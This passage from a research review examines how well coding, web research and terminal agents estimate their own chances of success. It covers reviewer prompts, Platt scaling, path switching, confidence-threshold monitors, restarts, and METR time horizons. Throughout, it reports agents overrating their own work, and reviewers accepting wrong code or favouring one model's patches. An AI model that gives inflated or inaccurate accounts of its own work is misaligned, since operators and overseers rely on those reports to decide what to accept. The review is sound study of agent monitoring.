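Having the reviewer look for bugs lowered overconfidence by 13 to 15 points but more than doubled the cost, from $0.23 to $0.52 a task, because the reviewer took nearly twice as many steps. One failed patch for a library catalogue added an identifier to the list of fields to fetch. The standard reviewer found this sensible and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer read further, noticed that another function would still leave the field out of the output, and gave it 25%.

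Every Brier score in the table is still worse than the score from ignoring the patches and stating the base rate for every task. That baseline would be 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude.

An improvement of this kind can come from lowering all the estimates or from lowering those for bad patches more. Kaddour and colleagues compared the drop on patches that passed with the drop on patches that failed. For GPT the drops were nearly equal, at 0.11 and 0.12, so the new prompt made the reviewer more pessimistic but no better at telling good patches from bad ones. For Gemini the drop was 0.05 on patches that passed and 0.18 on those that failed, and for Claude it was 0.08 and 0.16. The prompt may have helped these two reviewers tell good patches from bad ones, but neither difference is significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and p = 0.09 for Claude).

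Combining coding models may help less than combining image classifiers did, since the classifiers benefited from disagreement. Before starting work, the three coding models gave estimates on the same side of 50% for 87% of tasks, and they were right on only 13% of those. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

### Why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other

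The two studies differ most obviously in who gave the estimate. In the study by Barkan and colleagues, the agent estimated its own chances in the same conversation where it was working, and it could see its earlier estimates. Kaddour and colleagues had a fresh instance estimate the chances from the record of another agent's work. An agent that has just chosen an approach might be more inclined to defend it.

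Some evidence suggests that, once a patch is finished, it matters less than expected whether the model rates it in the same output or in a separate call. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on SWE-bench Verified patches from four models. AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.83 when the model rated its patch in the same output, and from 0.74 to 0.83 when a separate call to the same model rated it. Calibration error was also similar, and neither approach had the lower error on all four models. But the models wrote each patch in a single call, so the comparison doesn't test whether a long run makes an agent overrate its own work.

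Kaddour and colleagues also checked for favoritism on 25 tasks by having reviewers rate patches from their own model and from another. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, and Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own, by 19 points. Reviewers were overconfident in every combination of reviewer and patch.

The prompts also differed in wording. Barkan and colleagues told the agent at the start that 70 calls were more than it needed, then reminded it after each call how much of its budget remained, which might encourage optimism. Kaddour and colleagues asked the mid-run reviewer to consider whether the approach was sound, whether the agent had found the root cause and whether there were signs of confusion. Reviewers will often find confusion in unfinished work if they are asked to look for it.

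The tasks also differ. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, put the size of a SWE-bench Verified patch at 14 lines, compared with 107 in the SWE-bench Pro sample. An agent could plausibly look finished, and judge itself finished, much sooner on a 14-line fix. The models and the points of measurement differed too. Kaddour and colleagues always measured before the run was over, while the late steps of the other study include finished work. Confidence in Kaddour and colleagues' own study jumped once there was a finished patch, so the difference in timing alone might account for part of the disagreement.

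Neither study varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed, so the cause is still unclear. The easiest way to find out would be to take a set of recorded runs and, at the same step of each, ask both the acting agent and a fresh instance for an estimate, using the same wording.

Both studies also measure progress within a run, not task length. The 60th call of a run belongs to the same task as the first and has the same eventual outcome, so comparing the two calls cannot show whether agents are more overconfident on tasks that need more work.

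### Platt scaling on a hundred tasks

The bug-finding prompt lowered GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.30. Kaddour and colleagues report that Platt scaling, applied to the estimates from the standard prompt, lowered it to 0.01. They argue from this that the prompt did nothing for GPT's reviewer that a simple correction could not. The comparison is fair for that purpose, but it is not evidence that Platt scaling's two parameters solve the calibration problem for coding agents.

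They describe no held-out tasks or cross-validation for this fit, so they most likely fitted the map and scored it on the same 100 tasks. That would make a very low error almost automatic. The derivative of the log loss with respect to the constant b is the average of g(s) − y over the tasks, where g(s) is the corrected estimate and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. This derivative is zero at the minimum, so the corrected estimates average exactly the observed success rate, here 35%, however bad the raw estimates are.

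The other parameter, the slope, would be shallow because the raw estimates, with an AUROC of 0.58, only weakly separated correct patches from incorrect ones. The map would therefore give nearly every patch a probability close to 35%. Like the base-rate predictor on the ten invented runs, such a map has almost no calibration error but is little use for deciding which patches to accept.

An ECE of 0.01 on new data would be surprisingly good even for a perfect calibrator. If the true success rate were 35% and a forecaster gave that figure for each of 100 new tasks, the observed rate would still differ from it by about 4 points on average by chance, and ECE cannot be smaller than that gap. Cross-validation would have been better than scoring on the tasks used for fitting, but it would not have tested much more, because every fold comes from the same sample and has about the same success rate.

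The map has that success rate built in, which is a problem on a new repository. If the agent's patches succeed 70% of the time on a company's clean, well-tested codebase, and the reviewer's raw estimates still average 73%, the raw estimates are about right on average, but the corrected ones, at around 35%, are 35 points too low. If only 10% of patches succeed on a messy codebase, the corrected estimates are 25 points too high, though still much better than the raw ones. Nobody can tell which case applies without checking some outcomes in the new repository.

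The bug-finding prompt needs no labelled runs, but it has a similar weakness with GPT. It lowers every estimate by about the same amount, which helps only where the reviewer was already too optimistic.

*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports a similar result on short problems. Applying Platt scaling and isotonic regression to various uncertainty scores for generated code cut the Brier score substantially on BigCodeBench and another benchmark, MBPP+. But the corrected probabilities were barely more accurate than predicting the benchmark's overall pass rate for every problem.

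### Newer models

Newer models have replaced all those in the two studies. The strongest tested were GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5. As of December 2026, no published study seems to have asked these newer models for odds at each step of a coding run, though several have measured something close.

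The stated odds are also too high outside software engineering. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had agents build models to forecast financial returns and state the probability that their model would beat a simple historical average on later data. When the agents concluded that their model would do so, the mean stated probability was 59% for Opus, 69% for Sol and 66% for Terra, three commercial language models. The forecasts beat the historical average 41%, 48% and 35% of the time. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving each of 87 open mathematical problems and solved nine.

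Two studies asked coding agents to predict their score on hidden tests, which differs from their chance of success because a program that passes 80% of the tests scores high but still fails by the usual standard. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, gave each model the log of its own run and asked for a forecast in a single call without tools. It told the model that the hidden cases differed from the ones it had developed against, and asked it to name the main risk. Every model's average forecast was still too high, by 13 to 40 points, with Gemini 4 Argon's the furthest off.

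*AgentTime* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their scores on ProgramBench, another coding benchmark, by 20 points on average, and gave themselves high scores even on tasks they had failed. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points, and gave itself 86% on two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. This might be progress, but Opus 5 gave its estimates in a separate turn after the work, while the two older models gave theirs in the same turn. On one large task, two newer models recognized that the work had gone badly but still guessed around 70%, when the real scores were 7% and 14.5%.

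A change in a model's average optimism is weak evidence of whether it can tell its good work from its bad work. Cuadron and Gupta tested this ability more directly. They took wrong implementations from ten coding agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same agent. Each of the ten models then accepted or rejected every one of the 2,180 implementations without knowing which agent had written it.

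The reviewers were right 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Seven of them, including all four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, while the three OpenAI models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. This is a harder test than AUROC on a benchmark, where a reviewer can do fairly well just by giving lower odds to tasks that look difficult. Here the correct and wrong versions answer the same request, so the reviewer has to find the mistake.

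## Web research agents over dozens of steps

Unlike coding agents, which change files as they work, web research agents mostly read, so they can abandon one line of search and start another without undoing anything. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how well such an agent's confidence predicts the outcome at each stage of a run. They found that the agent was overconfident throughout, and that its confidence barely distinguished successful runs from failing ones until the end.

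The sample of 646 questions came from three sets. BrowseComp consists of questions about obscure facts that take persistent searching to find, with short answers that are easy to check. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), BrowseComp's writers confirmed that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent could not solve the questions. BrowseComp-zh is a Chinese counterpart, and Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions from many academic fields.

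Five open-weight models, with 27 billion to one trillion parameters, attempted every question eight times. The agents could search Google and read web pages, using up to 80 tool calls. Runs averaged 32 steps on BrowseComp, 21 on BrowseComp-zh and 14 on Humanity's Last Exam. The agents stated their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step, and a language model compared their final answers with the correct ones.

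### Overconfidence halfway and at the end

Halfway through the runs, the agents' mean confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs went on to succeed, and expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.46. By the end, mean confidence had fallen to 65% and ECE to 0.34. At both points, ECE equaled the gap between mean confidence and the success rate, so the agents were overconfident at practically every confidence level.

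In *BrowseConf*, Ou, Li and colleagues (2025) saw the same problem at the end of BrowseComp runs with two other open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b. When these models stated 90% to 94% confidence, they were right at most 53% of the time. Part of the reason may be that BrowseComp's question writers kept the questions that existing models got wrong, much as other researchers had picked photographs that fool image classifiers.

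The halfway figure is hard to interpret because, in their main prompt, Li and colleagues asked the agent how confident it was that "this step will yield high-value, relevant information", not how likely it was to answer the question correctly. An agent can reasonably be 77% confident that its next search will turn up something useful and still have only a 31% chance of answering the question. The final confidence figure probably does refer to the answer, since Li and colleagues took their agent setup from Ou and colleagues, who ask the agent how sure it is that its answer is correct. If so, only the final ECE of 0.34 is a real calibration error, and some of the improvement from 0.46 comes from the change of question.

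Calibration may also depend on whether the agent has already written its answer. *DualStake* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied small agents that answer short factual questions from an index of Wikipedia. The agents stated their confidence after their last search and again after writing the answer. In all four models, ECE was lower for the confidence stated before the answer, although the confidence stated afterward had a slightly higher AUROC in some models. Kaddour and colleagues found something similar with code, where reviewers became more confident once they saw a finished patch. So the gain in calibration late in a run probably comes from having all the evidence, and writing the answer may undo some of it.

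Li and colleagues did not fit a recalibration map, but Xu and colleagues tried temperature scaling on a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained to answer correctly. Scaling cut the average expected calibration error (ECE) over eight question sets from 0.518 to 0.151. On seven of the eight sets, the remaining error was almost exactly the distance between the model's accuracy and 50%, so the temperature was probably so high that it moved nearly every confidence to about 50%. The average Brier score after scaling was 0.249, and always giving 50% confidence would score 0.25. On the hardest set, where the model was right 11% of the time, ECE was still 0.396.

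### Discrimination arrives at the last step

To compare runs of different lengths, Li and colleagues took all runs of at least 11 steps and measured AUROC at 10% intervals of progress. As in the coding studies, this tracks how far along a run is, not how long the task is. They tested stated confidence and four measures based on token probabilities, such as average uncertainty across the words in a step.

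At the end of a run, stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85 across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, ranging from 0.74 to 0.92. Halfway through, no signal had a mean AUROC above 0.60, and nine tenths of the way through, none reached 0.70. Using the lowest confidence so far instead of the latest raised the halfway mean only from 0.60 to 0.62. Classifiers that combined all five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

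This result depends less on the wording of the prompt than the calibration figures do. One of the Qwen models was also asked for the probability that continuing on the current path would lead to the correct answer, either in the agent's own message or in a separate call. AUROC was again low for most of the run and rose sharply near the end.

The last step was also the most informative in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026), which ran an ordinary agent in two simulated environments, a household (ALFWorld) and an online store (WebShop). In the household, the agent's final confidence had an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.783 for its average confidence over the run. In the store, the figures were 0.863 and 0.758.

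### Path switching

Li and colleagues explain the weak early signal by path switching, in which an agent gives up its current search direction and tries another. Confidence stated before the switch refers to the abandoned direction. Their example is a BrowseComp run in which the agent had to identify someone who was headmaster of a school in the 1940s to 1960s, taught a future Nobel laureate, and became an ambassador in the 1970s. The answer is Francis L. Bartels of Ghana.

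| Step | Action | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for a headmaster who turned ambassador in the 1970s | 70% |
| 2 | Search for the same thing in other words | 65% |
| 3 | Switch: search for a headmaster whose student won a Nobel Prize | 60% |
| 4 | Switch: search for a laureate whose headmaster became an ambassador | 55% |
| 5 | Read the Wikipedia page on Bartels | 85% |
| 6 | Search for Nobel laureates among his school's former pupils | 90% |
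| 7 | Confirm the answer | 95% |

The agent's confidence fell over the first four steps, and the search it rated lowest led to Bartels. A monitor that stopped runs below 60% confidence would have stopped this one at that search.

They counted switches of approach by searching for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They found at least one in 87% of BrowseComp runs, 70% of BrowseComp-zh runs and 37% of Humanity's Last Exam runs, with averages of 8.5, 4.7 and 1.3 switches per run. The detector had almost no false positives when they checked it against hand labels on 200 runs, but it missed about a quarter of the real switches.

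They then lined up the runs on the last detected switch and calculated the rank correlation between confidence and correctness, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation stayed below 0.15 in the five steps before the switch for every combination of model and benchmark, and was 0.3 to 0.5 five steps after it. For GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, AUROC also rose at every level of difficulty between one step before the last switch and five steps after it, from 0.49 to 0.74 on hard questions, from 0.54 to 0.82 on medium ones and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones. So the rise is not just because hard questions cause both more switches and worse confidence.

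Confidence could still be more informative after the last switch because those steps come later in the run, when it is more informative anyway. Separating the two effects would require comparing runs at the same distance from the end, some of which had just switched and some of which had not. The results on Humanity's Last Exam also fit the switching explanation poorly, because the detector found no switch in 63% of runs there, but early confidence was about as uninformative as on the other benchmarks.

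Changing direction seems to be a normal part of successful research. *Explore Before Committing* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 300 BrowseComp problems, using a language model to label the direction of each search query. Success was highest in runs that often investigated specific candidates and also often changed direction. Runs that investigated specific candidates but rarely changed direction succeeded 25% of the time, and runs that changed direction often without specific candidates succeeded 26% of the time. A monitor that stopped runs whenever they changed direction would therefore stop some successful ones.

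The early part of a run contains some evidence about its outcome, but the agent's confidence mostly doesn't reflect it. Li and colleagues had another model, GLM-5.1, read GLM-4.7's unfinished BrowseComp runs and look for signs of trouble, such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, this monitor had an AUROC of 0.68, against 0.56 for the agent's confidence. At the end, the agent's confidence did better, with 0.93 against the monitor's 0.81. Path switching may explain why the agent's confidence is a poor early signal.

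### Terminal tasks and lasting effects

If path switching makes early confidence less informative, confidence should be more informative where switching is harder. Li and colleagues tested this on TerminalBench 2.0, where an agent's command-line actions create files, change code and alter the system. The benchmark has 89 tasks in software engineering, system administration, security and other fields. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task runs in its own container, an isolated copy of a computer system, and a test suite checks the result.

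The table gives the AUROC of stated confidence for the three models that Li and colleagues ran in both settings. The web research figures are averages over the three question sets.

| Model | Setting | 20% of run | 50% | 70% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | Web research | 0.576 | 0.594 | 0.625 | 0.852 |
| | TerminalBench | 0.660 | 0.717 | 0.716 | 0.789 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Web research | 0.561 | 0.585 | 0.593 | 0.851 |
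| | TerminalBench | 0.760 | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.866 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Web research | 0.533 | 0.583 | 0.532 | 0.855 |
| | TerminalBench | 0.674 | 0.655 | 0.710 | 0.851 |

AUROC halfway through a run was 0.66 to 0.78 on TerminalBench and just under 0.60 in web research. Agents also switched less on TerminalBench, where half the runs had a detected switch and the average was 2.1 switches per run. The researchers present these results as consistent with their hypothesis that lasting effects make early confidence more informative. For TerminalBench they report only AUROC, which doesn't measure overconfidence, so the agents there may have been just as overconfident as in web research.

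I don't think the comparison can show that lasting effects are the cause.

The two settings differ in many other ways, including subject matter, run length and how easily an agent can test its own work. TerminalBench's advantage was already present a fifth of the way into the runs and did not grow steadily afterwards, as it should have if lasting changes were gradually fixing the outcome. Agents' early confidence was also much less informative on Humanity's Last Exam than on TerminalBench, even though they switched less on Humanity's Last Exam.

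Differences in task difficulty could produce the same pattern, because an agent can raise its AUROC by recognizing hard tasks, even if it cannot tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the two abilities separately in 147,002 recorded runs of coding agents. A predictor that used only the success rate of other attempts at the same task reached an AUROC of 0.97 across tasks, although it cannot distinguish between attempts at the same task. Predictors that read the first 20,000 tokens of a run ranked attempts at the same task no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). By that point, 88% of the runs in the largest collection had run a test and 33% had edited code.

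These predictors used action counts and the text of the run, not the agent's stated confidence, and most agents had not yet edited anything, so this doesn't directly test the TerminalBench result. But it shows that lasting effects don't guarantee an informative early signal, and that the TerminalBench figures need a comparison within tasks.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined 47 failed coding runs on SWE-bench Verified to find where each went wrong. The researchers restarted the agent many times from intermediate steps and counted how often it succeeded from each one. In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop in the chance of success came at or before the agent's first edit. In 81% of cases the agent was only reading at that step. Typically it had adopted a wrong diagnosis, which stayed in its conversation history even though no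 file had changed. The exact steps are uncertain, since in simulations the method found the right one only 28% of the time. A web research agent also has a conversation history, so a wrong conclusion might persist there in the same way.

A better test would keep the tasks the same and change only whether actions have lasting effects. For example, one could let a terminal agent restore its container to any earlier state and see whether its halfway AUROC falls towards that of web research agents.

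### A fixed threshold

An operator could flag a run as a likely failure whenever confidence is below 0.8 or 0.9. Li and colleagues measured the precision of these flags (the share of flagged runs that fail) and their recall (the share of failing runs that are flagged). On average across the 15 combinations, 62% of runs failed. The last two columns of the table apply the paper's figures to 100 runs, of which 62 fail and 38 succeed. The results are approximate because the published figures are averages.

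| Point in run | Flag below | Precision | Recall | Successes flagged, of 38 | Success rate of unflagged runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 18 | 46% |
| Halfway | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 33 | 65% |
| End | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 2 | 52% |
| End | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 6 | 68% |

Only about 52% of runs with a confidence of 0.8 or higher at the end succeeded, compared with the 80% or more expected if confidence were calibrated. Flagging runs below 0.8 is nearly always correct, but it misses more than half of the failures. Raising the threshold to 0.9 catches three quarters of the failures, but only about 68% of the runs that aren't flagged succeed.

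Recalibration could help at the end of a run, because confidence there is good at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. An operator with labelled runs could measure how often answers stated at 90% confidence are correct and set the threshold accordingly. Ou and colleagues did a version of this, running their agent on 500 questions from a separate dataset and choosing the lowest threshold at which accuracy exceeded overall accuracy by a set percentage.

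Halfway through a run, the choice of threshold hardly matters. At 0.9, the rule flags about 93 of the 100 runs, and its precision of 0.64 is barely above the 0.62 expected from flagging runs at random. A recalibration map that keeps the runs in the same order can't fix this, because it only changes the threshold value needed to flag the same runs.

### Restarting or intervening during the run

An operator can act on low confidence either after the run or during it. Li and colleagues compared a published method of each kind. In Ou and colleagues' restart method, the agent finishes its run, and if its final confidence is below 0.9, it starts again from scratch with a list of its earlier answers, which the prompt describes as incorrect. It can make up to ten attempts. Zhang and colleagues' method checks confidence at every step. When confidence falls below 0.8, the agent has to reconsider its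 planned action, taking its own stated doubts into account, before it continues.

Restarting gave higher accuracy than reflection for a similar number of steps, with both models tested and on all three question sets. The step counts include the reflection steps and every step of the repeated attempts. Restarting may do better because reflection is often used on runs that don't need it. About 57 of 100 runs would be below 0.8 at the halfway point, and about 18 of those would have succeeded anyway. A restart at 0.9 affects only about 6 of the 38 successful runs, though in those cases the agent is told that a correct answer was wrong.

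Restarting also helped in the original experiments, where Ou and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on BrowseComp from 33.8% to 54.5% with an average of 3.9 attempts. Taking the most common answer from ten attempts gave 47.5%. But with DeepSeek-V3.1 on BrowseComp-zh, the ten-attempt vote did better, reaching 59.9% against 54.3% for restarting. They also tried giving each new attempt a summary of the failed one, but warn that this can make the agent overconfident in a wrong answer.

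Intervening during the run can work in other environments. Zhang and colleagues report that their full method, which also keeps past confidence statements in the agent's memory, raised success from 63.6% to 74.3% in the simulated household and from 29.3% to 42.9% in the online store. But reflection often raised confidence more in failed runs than in successful ones. Successful runs tended to start with high confidence, while in failed runs the agent sometimes became more confident in a mistaken plan as it reflected. Confidence before reflection and confidence after it are therefore different signals, and a threshold or calibration map fitted to one may not suit the other.

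A third option is to restart in the middle of a run, but this did badly with coding agents. Srinivasan and colleagues used recorded attempts to simulate restarting runs that had a low predicted chance of success after 20,000 tokens, within a total limit of 75,000. Letting every run continue solved more tasks in all four of their settings (46.2% against 41.5% in the largest). A restart discards the work so far and leaves fewer tokens for the new attempt, so it helps only if the predictor can identify the bad attempts.

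Restarting early raises the success rate if the signal for when to restart is good enough. Shen and colleagues restarted 30 failed runs at the point where they had measured better odds for a fresh start than for continuing, which came after seven steps on average. The fresh runs succeeded 39% of the time, against an estimated 26% for continuing. But measuring each run took an average of 331 extra continuations. When they instead used language models to read the transcript and mark the first mistake, they estimated that restarts lowered the success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points.

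## Whether overconfidence grows with task length

The studies of coding and web research agents tracked confidence from early to late in a run. They provide little evidence about what happens when an operator who has checked an agent on ten-minute jobs gives it one that would take a person two days. Answering that question requires comparing tasks that need very different amounts of work.

### Three things called length

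Length can mean how far along a run is, how many steps the agent took in total, or how much work the task needs. Progress through a run changes at each step, while the run's outcome stays the same. The total number of steps depends on both the task and the agent's behavior, because an agent that goes in circles produces a long run on an easy task. The work a task needs depends only on the task and can be estimated before the agent starts. Only this measure can show whether confidence that was accurate on small tasks stays accurate on large ones.

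METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to do it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is roughly what a new hire or freelancer with little background in the project could do in two hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. A task must also be a single piece of work that doesn't split into independent parts, so METR would count a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

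### If every step carried the same risk

In the simplest model of a long task, each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a single failure makes the whole run fail. A run of n steps then succeeds with probability p^n.

Suppose p is 0.99, a monitor averages the agent's confidence over all its steps, and a recalibration map is fitted on five-step tasks. The map converts the average confidence of 0.99 into the observed success rate of 95.1%. On longer tasks the average is still 0.99, so the map still gives 95.1%.

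| Steps | Success rate | Calibrator's estimate | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.1% | 95.1% | 0 |
| 20 | 81.8% | 95.1% | 13.3 |
| 50 | 60.5% | 95.1% | 34.6 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 95.1% | 58.5 |

The agent is as good at each step as before, and its confidence in each step is correct. The calibrator fails because an average does not reflect how many steps there were.

Multiplying the step confidences would be right in this model, but it magnifies small errors. If the agent states 99.5% for each step when the truth is 99%, the product is 2.4 points too high after five steps and 24 points too high after 100. The gap peaks at about 25 points near 140 steps, then shrinks as both the product and the true chance of success approach zero.

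### Where the simple model fails

Agents can recover from mistakes. For *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), people labeled all 8,509 steps in 1,000 recorded runs as correct, neutral or incorrect. The runs came from five models on four sets of tasks: HotpotQA and GAIA (looking up answers to questions), BFCL (calling software functions) and τ²-Bench (talking to simulated customers). Between 3.8% and 14.0% of the steps in successful runs were incorrect. On τ²-Bench, successful runs averaged 12.6 steps, 8% of them incorrect, or about one mistake per run. The simple model assumes that any mistake makes the run fail. If an agent repaired four of every five mistakes, a 1% failure rate per step would have the effect of a 0.2% rate, and success at 100 steps would be 82% instead of 37%.

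Failures also depend much more on the task than on luck within the run. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third and has mixed results on the rest. If each run were a coin toss, six runs of the same task would all end the same way only 3% of the time. If failure depended only on the task, an agent could always solve 95% of the tasks at every length and never solve the others. The calibrator fitted at five steps would then still be accurate at 100 steps.

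Steps also differ in importance. Fan and colleagues found that the first mistake often came at step one on HotpotQA and GAIA, but usually later on τ²-Bench. In coding runs, Shen and colleagues found that the largest drop in the chance of success usually came at or before the first edit. If a few decisions largely determine the outcome, fifty extra routine steps will lower the success rate by much less than the simple model suggests.

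### Success against human time

METR's measurements show how fast success actually falls as tasks get longer. It runs each agent several times on about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve:

P(success) = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)),

where t is the time a person needs and σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability. The parameter h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls. In a study of how its modelling choices affect the results, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. The 80% horizon, the length at which the agent should succeed four times in five, was a little over an hour.

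The next table gives success rates calculated from these two horizons, taking the 80% horizon as 1.1 hours. For comparison, it shows the rates the simple model would predict if it also had a 50% success rate at 12 hours. The last column shows the overconfidence of an imaginary agent that states 81% confidence on every task, which is accurate for one-hour tasks.

| Human time | Fitted curve | Simple model | Overconfidence at a constant 81% (points) |
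|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% | 99% | −9 |
| 1 hour | 81% | 94% | 0 |
| 4 hours | 65% | 79% | +16 |
| 8 hours | 56% | 63% | +25 |
| 16 hours | 46% | 40% | +35 |

The fitted curve starts lower and falls more slowly. Doubling the time a task takes a human cuts the agent's odds of success by only about a third, which makes sense if tasks of every length include some the agent can nearly always do and some it never can. An agent with constant confidence would still be badly overconfident on a two-day task.

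The real decline may be steeper than this, because a model's occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole fitted logistic curve. When METR refitted the curve for Opus 4.6, counting every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon dropped to nine hours and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. On the refitted curve, success falls from about 89% at one hour to 37% at 16 hours. An agent whose confidence matched its success rate at one hour and then stayed the same would be about 52 points overconfident at 16 hours, instead of 35. METR (2026) also notes that better results on hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon, because two parameters can't fit the top and bottom of the curve independently.

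The decline is also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models with a flexible curve. Difficulty for the models hardly changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Someone who checked a calibrator only on three-minute and 30-minute tasks might wrongly conclude that length makes no difference on longer tasks either.

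Human time is a rough measure. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. According to the release notes for the current set of tasks, METR (2026) had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR expects random errors in human times to lower the 80% horizon and raise the 50% horizon of the strongest models, which again flattens the curve.

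Difficulty also depends on more than task length. When METR left out the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, the time horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to a little over seven, almost entirely because the model did so well on a few public machine learning tasks. METR's tasks also have answers that a program can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update included work that depends on judgment. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. A calibrator given only the time such a task takes a human would probably be far too optimistic.

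Any map from human completion time to success rate also goes out of date quickly. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length the best models can handle doubles about every 3.6 months. Among earlier models, GPT-5 has a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person 2 hours 17 minutes, while the curve for Opus 4.6 gives 72%, so a map fitted on GPT-5 would underestimate Opus 4.6 by 22 percentage points at that length.

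### How fast confidence would have to fall

Overconfidence is mean confidence minus the success rate, so between a short task and a long one,

change in overconfidence = fall in success rate − fall in confidence.

Overconfidence grows with task length whenever confidence falls by less than the success rate does, so an agent can lower its confidence on longer tasks and still become more overconfident. For example, if an agent stated 85% confidence on one-hour tasks and 70% on 16-hour tasks, its overconfidence would grow from 4 percentage points to 24, based on the success rates on METR's curve.

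METR measured how agents' success falls as tasks get longer, but not how their confidence changes. The data that Nguyen and Fithian fitted record the model, task, outcome and human time for each run, but not the agent's confidence. The studies that did ask agents for their odds of success grouped the answers by position in the run, not by task length. Success clearly falls with length, and agents' confidence seems to respond only weakly to difficulty, so the evidence for growing overconfidence is partly indirect. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, for instance, agents' estimates before starting work only weakly separated the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Those were all coding tasks from one benchmark, though, and an agent might react more to the difference between a ten-minute task and a two-day task than to differences within a benchmark.

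METR's agents already attempt tasks that take humans anywhere from seconds to many hours, so it would be easy to test whether overconfidence grows with task length. One could ask each agent for its chance of success before it starts and again when it finishes, then compare the answers with the outcomes, grouping the tasks by length. Results for the longest tasks would be noisy, because only 31 tasks take eight hours or more and repeated runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome.

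If agents' confidence turns out not to depend on task length, a simple correction might work, provided that longer tasks bring only a prior shift, meaning a change in the base rate of success. On the fitted curve for Opus 4.6, the odds of success at 16 hours are a fifth of the odds at one hour. The correction would therefore divide the odds of every estimate on a 16-hour task by five, which would lower 90% (9 to 1) to 64% (1.8 to 1). It requires an estimate of how long each new task would take a human, and it would overcorrect an agent whose confidence already falls somewhat on long tasks.

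### Long runs are often failing runs

The number of steps is a convenient substitute for human time as a measure of task length, because every run log contains it. Wang, Peng and Wang (2026) used it in *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents*. They ran a basic agent on DeepSeek-v4-flash with a budget of 100 actions and grouped the runs by the number of actions the agent took before it stopped.

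| Benchmark | Success in runs of 1–20 actions | Success in runs of 61–100 actions |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (search in a fixed set of documents) | 97% (279 of 287) | 14% (24 of 170) |
| SWE-bench Lite (fixes to code repositories) | 85% (39 of 46) | 35% (34 of 98) |

The agent solved 68% of the BrowseComp-Plus tasks overall. A monitor that gave every run a 68% chance of success would look 29 points underconfident on the short runs and 54 points overconfident on the long ones. This is weaker evidence that overconfidence grows with length than it seems, because the agent stops when it finds the answer, which means many of the long runs are long because the agent is failing. Wang and colleagues warn that the pattern reflects both task difficulty and the agent's behavior, and that it doesn't show what would happen if the limit on actions changed.

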